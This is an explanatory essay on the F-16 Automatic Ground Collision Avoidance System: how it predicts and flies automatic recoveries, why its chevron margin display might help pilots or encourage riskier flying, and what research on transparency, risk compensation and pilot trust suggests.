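# Showing Operators the State of an Automatic Safety System: Ground Collision Avoidance as a Test Case

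## How automatic ground collision avoidance works and what it shows the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter aircraft when a crash into the ground is imminent, flies it clear and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On an ordinary flight the pilot never feels it act. If the system is close to taking control, two arrow-shaped marks called chevrons move towards each other on the head-up display, a glass panel that shows flight data over the pilot's view ahead.

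Whether the chevrons make flying safer is an open question. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, published in *Ergonomics in Design* in January 2016, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what made them trust or distrust Auto-GCAS. The pilots reported that the chevrons helped them anticipate the system. Lyons and colleagues cautioned, however, that the chevrons also tell pilots something about how near the ground is, and that a pilot under pressure to manoeuvre hard could use that knowledge to take more risks. Auto-GCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots go on flying just as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues reported no case of a pilot taking such risks, but they called for research on the possibility.

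### Why a warning is not enough

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) is a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or sees it too late. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) attribute to CFIT a quarter of the fighter aircraft that the US Air Force had lost over forty years. Sometimes the pilot is too busy or is staring at a target. Sometimes the pilot has spatial disorientation, which means that their sense of which way is up no longer matches what the aircraft is doing. Pilots can also pass out in a hard turn, when several times the normal force of gravity (g) drains blood from the brain. They call this G-induced loss of consciousness.

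*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An audible warning called "altitude, altitude" just before 11,000 feet and "pull up" at about 8,000. The instructor, watching from a second aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. Auto-GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student had been less than four seconds from death, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighter units.

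Warnings also work poorly for conscious pilots. A warning must sound early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and pull up, so it often sounds while the pilot still has the aircraft under control. Griffin and colleagues report that pilots learned to ignore these early warnings. An automatic recovery does not have to allow for a pilot's reaction time, so it can start much later. Pilots tolerate Auto-GCAS because it acts so late, but this also means that, without some display, they have no sign of the system until the last second or so.

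### From a map to a fly-up

The calculation starts with the aircraft's position over a digital terrain map. A 1980s prototype relied on a radar altimeter, which detected the ground directly beneath the aircraft but not the terrain ahead. The later design combines satellite and inertial navigation with stored elevation data, so the software can examine terrain several miles away in any direction. That data has to be loaded before take-off, and the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2F-16V3* (2026), the current operating manual for F-16 crews, makes mission planners responsible for adequate coverage. If the data is missing or corrupt, Auto-GCAS protects the aircraft only down to 50 feet above mean sea level, so it provides no protection over a high plateau.

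The software then projects the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began at that instant, rather than the path it will take if nobody acts. The recovery is a fixed manoeuvre called the fly-up, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls 5 g. The software repeatedly recomputes the path from the aircraft's current speed, bank and dive angle.

A scanning routine reduces the terrain map to a two-dimensional outline of the ground ahead, like the side view of a mountain range. Griffin and colleagues describe the scanned area as a fan whose narrow end sits just in front of the aircraft. In a turn the fan leans into the turn, and in a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The routine divides this area into strips across the line of flight and keeps only the highest point in each strip.

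The software then lays the projected fly-up over this outline. If the path touches the terrain at any point, with some allowance for error, the software requests a fly-up, and another piece of software, the flight control coupler, commands the roll and the pull. Separate monitors check beforehand that the navigation and other supporting equipment is working properly. As soon as the aircraft's course clears the terrain, the fly-up ends and the pilot has control again. A conscious pilot can also help. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g on top of the automatic recovery and levelled out higher than the software alone would have managed.

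Hobbs and colleagues class Auto-GCAS as a form of run-time assurance, or safety filter: a monitor that lets the pilot's commands through untouched until a safety limit is near and then replaces them. They define the limit mathematically. Let $x$ be the state of the aircraft (its position, speed and attitude), $C_A$ the set of states in which it has not hit anything, and $\phi^{u_b}(t;x)$ the state it reaches $t$ seconds after a backup manoeuvre $u_b$ begins, here the fly-up. The safe states are then

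$$C_S = \{x : \phi^{u_b}(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for all } t \geq 0\}.$$

A state is safe if a fly-up starting there would never hit the ground. An aircraft in a steep dive just above a ridge is still in $C_A$ because it has not hit anything, but it may have left $C_S$ some time ago. Nothing outside the cockpit marks the edge of $C_S$, so the pilot judges it by eye and experience. The software computes the edge, and the chevrons are the only display of that result the pilot sees before a fly-up.

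### Why avoiding collisions comes last

The design follows three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. According to Griffin and colleagues, the system therefore goes into an inactive state if preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

Auto-GCAS puts collision avoidance last among its priorities because it can prevent collisions only if pilots leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to pilots' acceptance. They cite one pilot's prediction, from a psychological study made during development, that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

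Under this ranking, Auto-GCAS does not act in some situations even though the aircraft may be heading for the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the requirements in general form. The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, when its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) is too high, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Without the last rule, a faulty inertial navigation system could cause the software to reverse up and down, roll the aircraft onto its back and pull it into the ground.

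### The nuisance budget

The second principle, do not impede, required a numerical limit on how early a recovery can begin without the pilot resenting it. Designers of earlier systems had measured earliness as height above the ground. The Auto-GCAS team measured it in time and went to the pilots to find the limit.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe the flight tests, which they date to 1997 (Hobbs and colleagues say 1995). Pilots flew at terrain with various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and g loads. In each run, they began a hard recovery when they reached their personal limit of comfort, then rated the anxiety they felt at that moment. Analysts could use the ratings to account for mistimed recoveries, since a pilot who felt unusually anxious had probably started the recovery later than intended,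 and one who felt little anxiety had probably started it too soon.

The pilots accepted a recovery that was both aggressive and timely. An aggressive recovery used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability. A timely one started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive recovery would just miss the ground. The time between the start of the recovery and that last moment is the nuisance budget. The same 1.5 seconds should hold for any type of aircraft, because the aggressive pull already reflects what a given aircraft can do. However, this result rests on test pilots who were alert, expected the ground and had chosen to dive at it.

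For example, an F-16 flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive travels 375 metres in 1.5 seconds and loses about 190 metres of height. The pull-out takes about another 210 metres, assuming flat ground, level wings, constant speed and the full 5 g from the start. The pilot's comfort limit in this dive is therefore at roughly 400 metres. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, it is at about 90 metres. A system with a single trigger height would therefore activate far too early in the shallow dive or far too late in the steep one.

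The pull has to be aggressive so that the recovery can start late. At a gentle 2 g, the pull-out from the 30-degree dive would need about 800 metres instead of 210, and it would have to begin at a height where most fighter pilots would see no danger. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration of how to bring the system to light aircraft, also links hard pulls to few nuisance activations. It takes its definition of a nuisance from the standards for civil terrain warnings: an alert that is unnecessary in the circumstances, from equipment that is working as designed. Whether an alert is a nuisance is therefore a matter of judgement, and a fault in the equipment is a separate problem.

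The 1.5 seconds is a limit on how early the fly-up may begin, and the fly-up normally begins later. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team designed it to start with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. In the 30-degree dive, that leaves about 30 to 100 metres of spare height, compared with 190 metres at the 1.5-second limit. The fly-up is designed to start later than the limit because engineers treated the 1.5 seconds as an allowance for error, as Niedober and colleagues explain. The terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery are all slightly wrong, so the software has to start the fly-up a little before the last possible moment. As long as the errors add up to less than 1.5 seconds, an alert pilot should not object.

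The seconds measure the time left until the last possible recovery, not until impact, though accounts of the system repeatedly confuse the two. Burns spoke loosely of pilots staying 1.5 seconds from impact, but *Helping Pilots Avoid the Ground* (2007), an article from the development years, correctly counts to the "point of no return". In the worked example of a dive, an aircraft at the comfort limit is still more than three seconds from the ground along its present path.

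### What appears in the cockpit

The two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches a possible collision, so the pilot can tell when a fly-up is about to begin. They form a margin display, which shows how close the system is to intervening rather than whether it is on, off or broken. Lyons and colleagues describe how the chevrons move but do not say how many seconds before a fly-up they first appear. This timing matters a good deal, because an alert pilot would see chevrons that appeared two seconds before a fly-up before the point at which the pilot would pull up anyway, while chevrons that appeared only half a second before would do little more than show that the fly-up was about to happen.

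An audible warning also sounds before the system takes over, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Under the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list, the system must notify the pilot when a fly-up starts, when it ends, and when the aircraft is too slow for one. Monitors must also report a failed subsystem to Auto-GCAS, which must then refrain from acting, but no listed requirement says that the pilot must be told. Hobbs and colleagues print only a selection of the requirements, so the aircraft may well have a failure indication, which would be more important than the chevrons to a pilot who has come to count on the system.

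LeClair and colleagues propose a system for light aircraft that detects a threat, alerts the pilot that it is about to act, and only then begins the recovery.

The pilot can choose between two levels of protection. The "norm" mode keeps safety buffers suited to most flying, while the "min" mode shrinks them, which gives less protection but lets the pilot fly very low without nuisance fly-ups. The pilot can also interrupt a fly-up, turn the whole system off, or start a recovery manually. On Fighter Sweep, a website on fighter aviation, an F-16 pilot explains that a manual recovery might be needed because disorientation at night can leave a pilot awake and aware of being in trouble, but with no reliable idea of which way to pull.

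The Air Force manual requires flight leads to cover the use of Auto-GCAS warnings in every briefing for a low-level flight. How a pilot interprets two converging marks will depend partly on how the flight lead explained their purpose.

### What the 98 per cent figure measures

Descriptions of Auto-GCAS nearly always include the figure of 98 per cent. Lyons and colleagues write that the system was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a short public summary from the Air Force Research Laboratory, applies the figure to ground collisions, which account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities. In both cases, the figure is the share of past accidents that the system would have prevented. Griffin and colleagues claim that it would have prevented all historic F-16 ground collisions that happened with the landing gear up. This restriction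 makes sense because the system stays inactive during landing.

The 98 per cent figure describes historical crashes, in which pilots flew without Auto-GCAS and mostly had no idea that they were about to hit anything. Later in the same article, however, Lyons and colleagues write of "98% reliability" in preventing CFIT, and Hobbs and colleagues repeat the phrase. A pilot could reasonably take that to mean that 98 of every 100 dives at the ground will end in a rescue, which nobody has measured. If pilots with the system began to fly closer to the ground on purpose, they would meet the terrain at different speeds, angles and g loads from the pilots in the accident files, and the figure would no longer apply to them. It therefore depends on the same assumption as the rest of the design, that people fly as they did before.

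Flight tests come closer to giving a rate per encounter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team in one programme at Edwards flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, over terrain that included the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. Test crews had set up these encounters deliberately and were watching the aircraft closely. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the number of rescues in service at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, but this is not a success rate either, because it leaves out the times when the system failed or was off.

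### Trust, misuse and disuse

Lyons and colleagues define trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability in relation to someone or something else. A pilot who leaves Auto-GCAS on accepts that software may take control of the aircraft a few hundred feet above the ground. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Niedober and colleagues use the standard terms for the results of trusting a system too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation too heavily, or for purposes its designers never intended, and disuse is rejecting it or leaving it off and so losing its benefit.

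Most of the design effort went into preventing disuse, which is understandable because pilots had been ignoring warnings or switching them off for years. The nuisance budget, the familiar roll and pull, and the off switch all help keep pilots from wanting the system removed. The chevrons help too, since a fly-up is less of a shock when the pilot sees it coming. But Lyons and colleagues worried about misuse. Pilots who believe that Auto-GCAS will always save them may fly more boldly and begin to treat it as a combat tool, and a margin display would make it easier to do that with some precision.

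In the 30-degree dive, a pilot who pulls up at the usual limit of comfort has about 190 metres of height to spare. A pilot who has learned to wait until the chevrons almost meet has somewhere between 30 and 100 metres, and depends on a fly-up that the software will not start if a sensor has just failed.

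## What transparency means, and why it could help or harm

The pilot who waits for the chevrons to meet knows how close a fly-up is, but may not know that a sensor has just failed. A designer could add a warning light for the sensor. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would say the light and the chevrons both make Auto-GCAS more transparent. A network engineer might say the opposite, because in networking a transparent system is one its users never notice.

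### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, give these opposite meanings separate names. Seeing-into transparency makes the automation's responsibilities, goals, inner workings and performance visible. Seeing-through transparency makes the automation disappear, so that the operator of a remote vehicle, for example, seems to be handling it directly. To end the confusion, Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the seeing-into kind "apparency", a word from a 1978 study of undersea robots.

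Auto-GCAS has some of both kinds of transparency. For nearly all of a flight the pilot sees through it, as the principle of not impeding the pilot requires. In the last moments before a fly-up, the chevrons let the pilot see into it, but only partly. Skraaning and colleagues call this middle ground a "translucent box", which gives an operator useful but limited insight. The chevrons fit the description well, since they reduce a terrain scan and a projected flight path to two marks without showing the scan or the path.

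Hidden automation can work very well. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of grip during braking and steering. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives a year and see little technical reason to show drivers its workings. They treat the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots fought a hidden function fed by a faulty sensor, as a caution about hiding automation, not a refutation of it. They also report that designers have no guidance on when to hide automation and when to show it. Drivers keep steering while stability control works, whereas an Auto-GCAS fly-up takes control of the whole aircraft from the pilot, so an unexpected fly-up is a much bigger surprise.

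Engineers can also understand a system completely while its user sees nothing of it. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, call Auto-GCAS a white box, meaning that its workings are fully known. They treat the pilot as the black box, whose output the software has to monitor because nobody can verify it in advance.

### What a machine could disclose

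The 2016 study of Auto-GCAS took its idea of transparency from an earlier paper by its lead author. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had mostly reduced the idea to explanations of odd behaviour or figures for reliability. He proposed a wider list, written for robots but meant for autonomous systems in general. Four of its items describe the machine and its surroundings:

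- The intentional model covers why the machine exists and how it will behave towards people in broad terms. If a machine can override a human instruction, Lyons argues, its user should know that this is possible, and when and why it might happen.
- The task model covers the machine's current goal, its progress, its capabilities in the present conditions and its errors.
- The analytical model covers the principles by which it reaches decisions.
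- The environment model covers what it has detected about terrain, weather, threats and time pressure.

Lyons adds two items about the human side. A teamwork model shows who is currently responsible for which task, and a human-state model shows what the machine has detected about the person's workload, distress or fatigue. Auto-GCAS has no human-state information to show. Its calculation uses the aircraft's path and the terrain, so the same dive would trigger the same fly-up whether the pilot was unconscious or diving on purpose.

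Lyons names two ways to make a machine transparent, displays and training, and thinks training is especially useful for conveying the machine's purpose and the principles behind its decisions. A pilot can learn on the ground what Auto-GCAS is for, how its designers ranked its priorities and how it determines when to act, so the display only needs to show information that changes during the flight.

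The best-known alternative came from the US Army Research Laboratory a year later. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an automated agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model, usually shortened to SAT, adapts the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. SAT has three corresponding levels of information:

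- Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 is its projection of the future: likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those estimates.

In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues do not require this of SAT, and suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The chevrons show even less, giving only a projection with no indication of uncertainty. The pilot has to know the proposed action from training.

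SAT has shaped much of the research on transparency, although Skraaning and colleagues found its early tests too inconsistent to validate it. It also suits an agent that recommends a plan and waits for approval better than it suits Auto-GCAS, which does neither. For a system like Auto-GCAS, it is more useful to sort information by what the operator could do with it.

| What the system could show | Example for Auto-GCAS | What the pilot could do with it |
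|---|---|---|
| Status | On, off, failed, or inhibited because the aircraft is too slow | Stop counting on protection, or restore it |
| Margin | The converging chevrons | Expect the fly-up, pull up sooner, or fly closer on purpose |
| Intended manoeuvre | A roll to wings level and a 5 g pull | Prepare for it and avoid opposing it |
| Reasons | The ridge that the projected fly-up would touch | Judge whether the fly-up was justified |
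| A record after the event | Flight path, time remaining and control movements | Report a fault, or change how they fly |

The categories overlap a little. If the margin suddenly disappears from the display, the danger may have passed or the system may have failed, and a pilot would need the status to know which. Status can matter for a whole sortie, while the margin matters for a few seconds. Nobody could read an explanation in that time, so reasons are mostly useful afterwards, alongside the record. The intended manoeuvre hardly needs a display in Auto-GCAS because it never varies, but a system that could either climb or turn the aircraft would be harder to anticipate.

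### Why a display should help

The most direct argument for the chevrons is that they prevent surprise. A pilot who does not expect a fly-up may mistake it for a malfunction and fight it, and the design lets the pilot interrupt the recovery. After watching the chevrons close, the pilot knows what is about to happen and why. The test pilots reported this benefit to Lyons and colleagues.

The argument holds only if the pilot is conscious and looking at the head-up display, where the chevrons appear. They cannot help an unconscious pilot, as in the Arizona dive, or one who is looking over a shoulder at another aircraft. Familiarity also gives pilots some reason to trust the fly-up without any display. The test pilots said separately that they trusted it because it resembles the recovery pilots already practise. The chevrons therefore help most when a conscious pilot is facing forward and has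 misjudged the ground, and the size of the benefit depends on how many fly-ups involve such a pilot.

Displaying the system's state also helps people catch faults. If the terrain data failed to load, a status message before take-off would let the crew reload it or plan a higher route, and a message in flight would let the pilot climb. This works only if the system detects its own fault and the pilot has time to respond. Auto-GCAS monitors its supporting equipment, so it should be able to report many failures well before they matter. But if a failure occurred half a second before a fly-up, the pilot would not have time to respond to a warning light.

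A margin display can help a pilot notice faults that the monitors miss, which a failure light cannot do. Suppose the navigation system places the aircraft ten miles from its true position without detecting the error. The status would still read "on", but a pilot might see the chevrons converge over open sea, or see no chevrons while a mountainside filled the view, and realise that something was wrong. The second case would be harder to catch, because the pilot would have to notice that the chevrons were missing while flying low and fast, after weeks in which the display had been right.

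The remaining argument for transparency is that pilots who understand a system should be less likely to turn it off. Hobbs and Li say that people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly when it makes a mistake. A pilot who could see the ridge that caused an apparently pointless fly-up might conclude that the system had made a sensible calculation, and leave it on.

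However, transparency does not have to raise trust. Chen and colleagues say that an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less. Alongside misuse and disuse, they describe two good outcomes: accepting automation when it is accurate, and overriding it when it is not. A good display should produce more of both, so some pilots will sometimes rely on the system less. Skraaning and colleagues add that trust has many sources besides disclosure. The test pilots said they trusted Auto-GCAS mainly because it was free from false alarms, which was a result of the nuisance budget. Users would probably abandon a system with a bad nuisance record, however transparent it was.

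### Why a margin display could do harm

In slides from March 2015, *Human-Machine Trust Research*, Lyons (2015) had already listed the chevrons among the concerns arising from the Auto-GCAS field study, along with rumours, misuse, disuse and pilot culture. The 2016 article gives its argument about the chevrons in only a few sentences. The argument depends on four premises: that the chevrons reveal the threshold for a fly-up, that pilots gain something by flying closer to it, that they will do so, and that the system sometimes fails close to the threshold.

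Pilots could learn something about the threshold without chevrons by triggering fly-ups in training. But this knowledge would not transfer well, because the threshold shifts with speed, dive angle, bank and terrain. The chevrons combine these variables into a single gap that the pilot can watch. The earlier they appear, the more useful they are both for anticipating a fly-up and for flying close to the threshold.

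Whether pilots gain by flying closer to the ground depends on the flight, and on a routine transit they gain nothing. Lyons and colleagues have in mind pilots who must manoeuvre intensely, such as one trying to shake off an opponent near the ground. Even in combat, a fly-up at the wrong moment would ruin an attack, so pilots have a reason to avoid triggering one. The worry remains, though, because an aggressive pilot does best by getting as close as possible without triggering a fly-up, and the chevrons are well suited to that. Such a pilot might trigger fewer fly-ups than a cautious colleague who misjudged a ridge.

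The premise that the system sometimes fails is the easiest to accept, because the software does not act in some conditions and the terrain map contains errors. The chevrons do not give the pilot an independent check on these failures, because the same software drives them. If the map puts a ridge 40 metres too low, the fly-up will come too late, and the chevrons will also show more room than there is. Pilots who judge the gap by eye and use the chevrons as a backup have a second source of information, which they lose if they fly by the chevrons alone.

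The argument also assumes that pilots will use the safety margin to take more risks. Nobody has shown that they do, and the reasons to expect it come mostly from research on road safety.

### Whether people spend safety

Behavioural adaptation is a change in how people operate after a safety measure is introduced, and it can offset part of the measure's benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of American car regulations. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the regulations required seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He reasoned that drivers also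 value things other than safety, such as arriving sooner, so they drive faster when crashes become less deadly.

Peltzman's critics disputed the size of the effect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other studies that had found large reductions in occupant deaths, though Peltzman had argued that extra deaths among people outside the cars cancelled such gains. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, analysed changes over time and found some offsetting, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

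*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, a later economic study of airbags and antilock brakes, reports that most tests of the idea have found some offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate figures. National totals cannot show whether the drivers with the new equipment were the ones who changed how they drove. Judging the chevrons from the Air Force's annual crash totals would have the same weakness.

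The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. As Hoyes and colleagues explain in *Risk homeostasis theory*, the target depends on the costs and benefits of both cautious and dangerous behaviour, and the feedback works across a whole population. According to the theory, a measure that didn't change these costs and benefits would have no lasting effect on accidents. Wilde claimed that road safety research had validated the theory, but O'Neill and Williams flatly rejected that claim in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, on behalf of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

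The worry about Auto-GCAS does not depend on Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis being right. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes his theory from the more modest idea of risk compensation. Compensation requires only that a behaviour that lowers a danger prompts another that raises it. Homeostasis also requires a psychological mechanism that keeps perceived risk at a preferred level. The study found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that compensation was at best partial. Partial compensation is enough to make a display harmful if the display itself brings only a small benefit.

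People can respond to a change in safety only if they know about it. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* gives the example that better brakes encourage a driver to go faster, whereas a shatterproof windscreen does not. The driver feels the better brakes at every junction and can use them to brake later, but notices nothing different about the windscreen until a crash. By this reasoning, the chevrons make Auto-GCAS more like the brakes than the windscreen, because they show the pilot a hidden protection in a form that the pilot can use from moment to moment.

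The distinction fits Peltzman's own case badly. Padded panels and collapsing steering columns do not change how a car feels to drive, so if his drivers did compensate, it must have been because they knew their cars were safer. Pilots also know that they have Auto-GCAS, whether or not it shows them anything, so they might compensate in the same way.

A bicycle helmet experiment raises a similar problem. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. They presented the helmet only as a mount, and the laboratory tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. The helmet group still scored higher on measures of risk-taking and sensation-seeking. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously activated ideas of safety. If so, people can become bolder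 without a safety margin they can use. However, laboratory scores are weak evidence of how pilots would fly low over a ridge, and the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reports mixed results from studies of cyclists on real roads.

One reason to expect less compensation in a fighter than in a car is that a pilot who flies too close to the ground bears most of the extra risk personally. In Peltzman's account, much of the extra risk from driving falls on pedestrians and other people outside the car. But a pilot in combat faces an opponent who punishes caution, which drivers rarely do, so the pilot may have a very good reason to accept a higher chance of hitting the ground.

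### Distraction and overload

A display can also do harm by taking attention away from flying, even if it doesn't change anyone's appetite for risk. Hobbs and Li list "appropriate transparency" among the principles that contributed to Auto-GCAS's safety. By this they mean that explanations should not cause overtrust, distract the operator or become a nuisance. Lyons warned in 2013 that too much information, or a display that people cannot read intuitively, may confuse and frustrate them. Skraaning and colleagues think designers of advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators if they try to show everything.

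Chen and colleagues explain that more transparency should mean more work because the operator has more to read and process. They also describe two ways to reduce this work. The machine can do some of the processing, for example by calculating a projected outcome so that the operator doesn't have to work it out from raw data. Designers can also combine several quantities in one simple graphic, using properties such as line thickness or symbol size. The chevrons do both, so the pilot can watch a gap instead of combining height, speed, dive angle and the shape of the ground.

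The display therefore takes little of the pilot's attention on an ordinary flight. It takes the most when the chevrons are moving, which is also when the pilot most needs to look at the terrain. A pilot who stares at the gap may miss a power line that the terrain map does not contain. Letting pilots choose how much to see may not solve this problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that letting operators choose the level of transparency did not make their use of automation more accurate than a fixed level did, although greater transparency generally improved accuracy.

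Too many lights can also overload a pilot. If a cockpit had a separate indication for every subsystem that Auto-GCAS depends on, the pilot would have to work out which failures mattered. A single light meaning "no protection" would be more useful, with the details recorded for maintenance crews.

### Why failure lights mostly escape the objection

The risk-taking argument is about margin displays, and very little of it applies to failure lights. A failure light doesn't show pilots a threshold they could fly close to, and when it comes on, it gives them a reason to fly higher. If a pilot has been relying too heavily on Auto-GCAS, the light interrupts that reliance when it is most dangerous. The same is true of an indication that the system is inhibited because the aircraft is too slow.

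A small part of the objection still holds. A pilot may take the absence of a warning as proof that the system works, although the monitors cannot detect every fault. A steady "on" light might also lead people to take more risks, as wearing a helmet did in Gamble and Walker's study. But without any light, the same pilot would probably assume that the system was working anyway, even after it had failed.

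The other kinds of information fall between these two. Showing the intended manoeuvre reveals almost nothing about the threshold. Showing the reasons for a fly-up could teach pilots where the threshold lies, though slowly and after the event. A record could help or harm, since a squadron commander might use it to spot pilots who habitually fly too close, while the pilots might use it to compare how close they got. The danger comes almost entirely from the chevrons, so rejecting "transparency" in general would mean giving up the failure light as well.

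### A simple model of the trade-off

Some arithmetic shows how the two effects compete. Let $N$ be the number of dangerous approaches to the ground, over some period, that pilots do not correct themselves. Let $p$ be the chance that the system fails to prevent the resulting crash, whether because it is broken, inhibited, switched off or too late. The expected number of crashes is then

$$C = N \times p.$$

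All the values below are invented for illustration. The value 0.02 is not a measured failure rate, although it may remind readers of the 98 per cent figure for past accidents.

| Illustrative case | $N$ | $p$ | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic system | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| System without a display | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Display makes the system more effective but pilots bolder | 15 | 0.015 | 0.225 |
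| Failure light makes the system more effective, pilots unchanged | 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Margin display prompts pilots to correct more approaches | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

In the third case the display cuts the failure chance by a quarter, but 50 per cent more approaches go uncorrected, so the result is slightly worse than having no display. The display is worthwhile if $N$ rises by less than about 33 per cent, because $0.02 / 0.015 \approx 1.33$. $N$ could also fall, as in the last row, because a pilot who has misjudged a valley may see the chevrons and pull up before the fly-up is needed.

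Having a display makes far less difference than having the system. To cancel the whole benefit of Auto-GCAS, as strict risk homeostasis would predict, pilots would have to make 500 uncorrected approaches for every 10 they made before. On these numbers, behavioural adaptation is a very weak objection to the system, though it is a serious objection to a particular display.

Whether pilots switch the system off matters much more than the details of the display. Suppose that, without the chevrons, distrustful pilots had the system off during one dangerous approach in twenty. The overall failure chance would rise from 0.02 to about 0.07, and expected crashes from 0.2 to about 0.7. If the chevrons persuaded all of those pilots to leave it on, $N$ could more than triple before the display did net harm. Whether the chevrons have any such effect depends on how pilots behave, which the model does not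 predict.

The model also assumes that $p$ is the same for every approach, which may be wrong for the ones that a display adds. In the example of the bolder pilots, if the failure chance stays at 0.015 for the original 10 approaches, the 5 additional ones would need a failure chance of 0.01 or less for the display to break even. If the system failed in 5 per cent of the additional approaches, the total would be 0.4 crashes, twice the figure without a display. The failure chance in these approaches could be lower or higher than in the original ones. A pilot who came close on purpose is awake and can add a harder pull to the fly-up, as the first pilot the system saved did. But a pilot who is manoeuvring hard near the ground is also more likely to be flying slowly or at a high angle of attack, and the software will not start a fly-up in those conditions.

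## What pilots and engineers report

The model does not specify two quantities: how often pilots come too close to the ground without correcting it, and how often they have Auto-GCAS switched off when they do. Both depend on pilots, so researchers began by asking them. From 2012 to 2014 Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led a study of how culture and organisation affect trust in the system. Air Force researchers then continued the work in the field, examining how pilots respond to the system, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Researchers first interviewed test pilots and engineers who had worked on the system, and later interviewed squadron pilots whose aircraft had been fitted with it.

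### Fifteen test pilots and an argument about the chevrons

The fullest account of the test pilots is *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, a 2014 conference paper by Koltai, Ho and colleagues. The 2016 article by Lyons and colleagues comes from the same project and also has 15 test pilots, so it almost certainly reports the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

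The 14 men and one woman were between 28 and 65 years old. All had flown Auto-GCAS at least once during its thirty years of development, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. Each filled in an online questionnaire about the system and the people who built it, then gave an interview of 20 minutes to an hour about what had made them trust or distrust it. The researchers had planned two-hour interviews, but the pilots were too busy. The researchers also watched test missions from briefing to debriefing and attended test pilots' conferences and meals. They looked for recurring themes in this material rather than testing a hypothesis.

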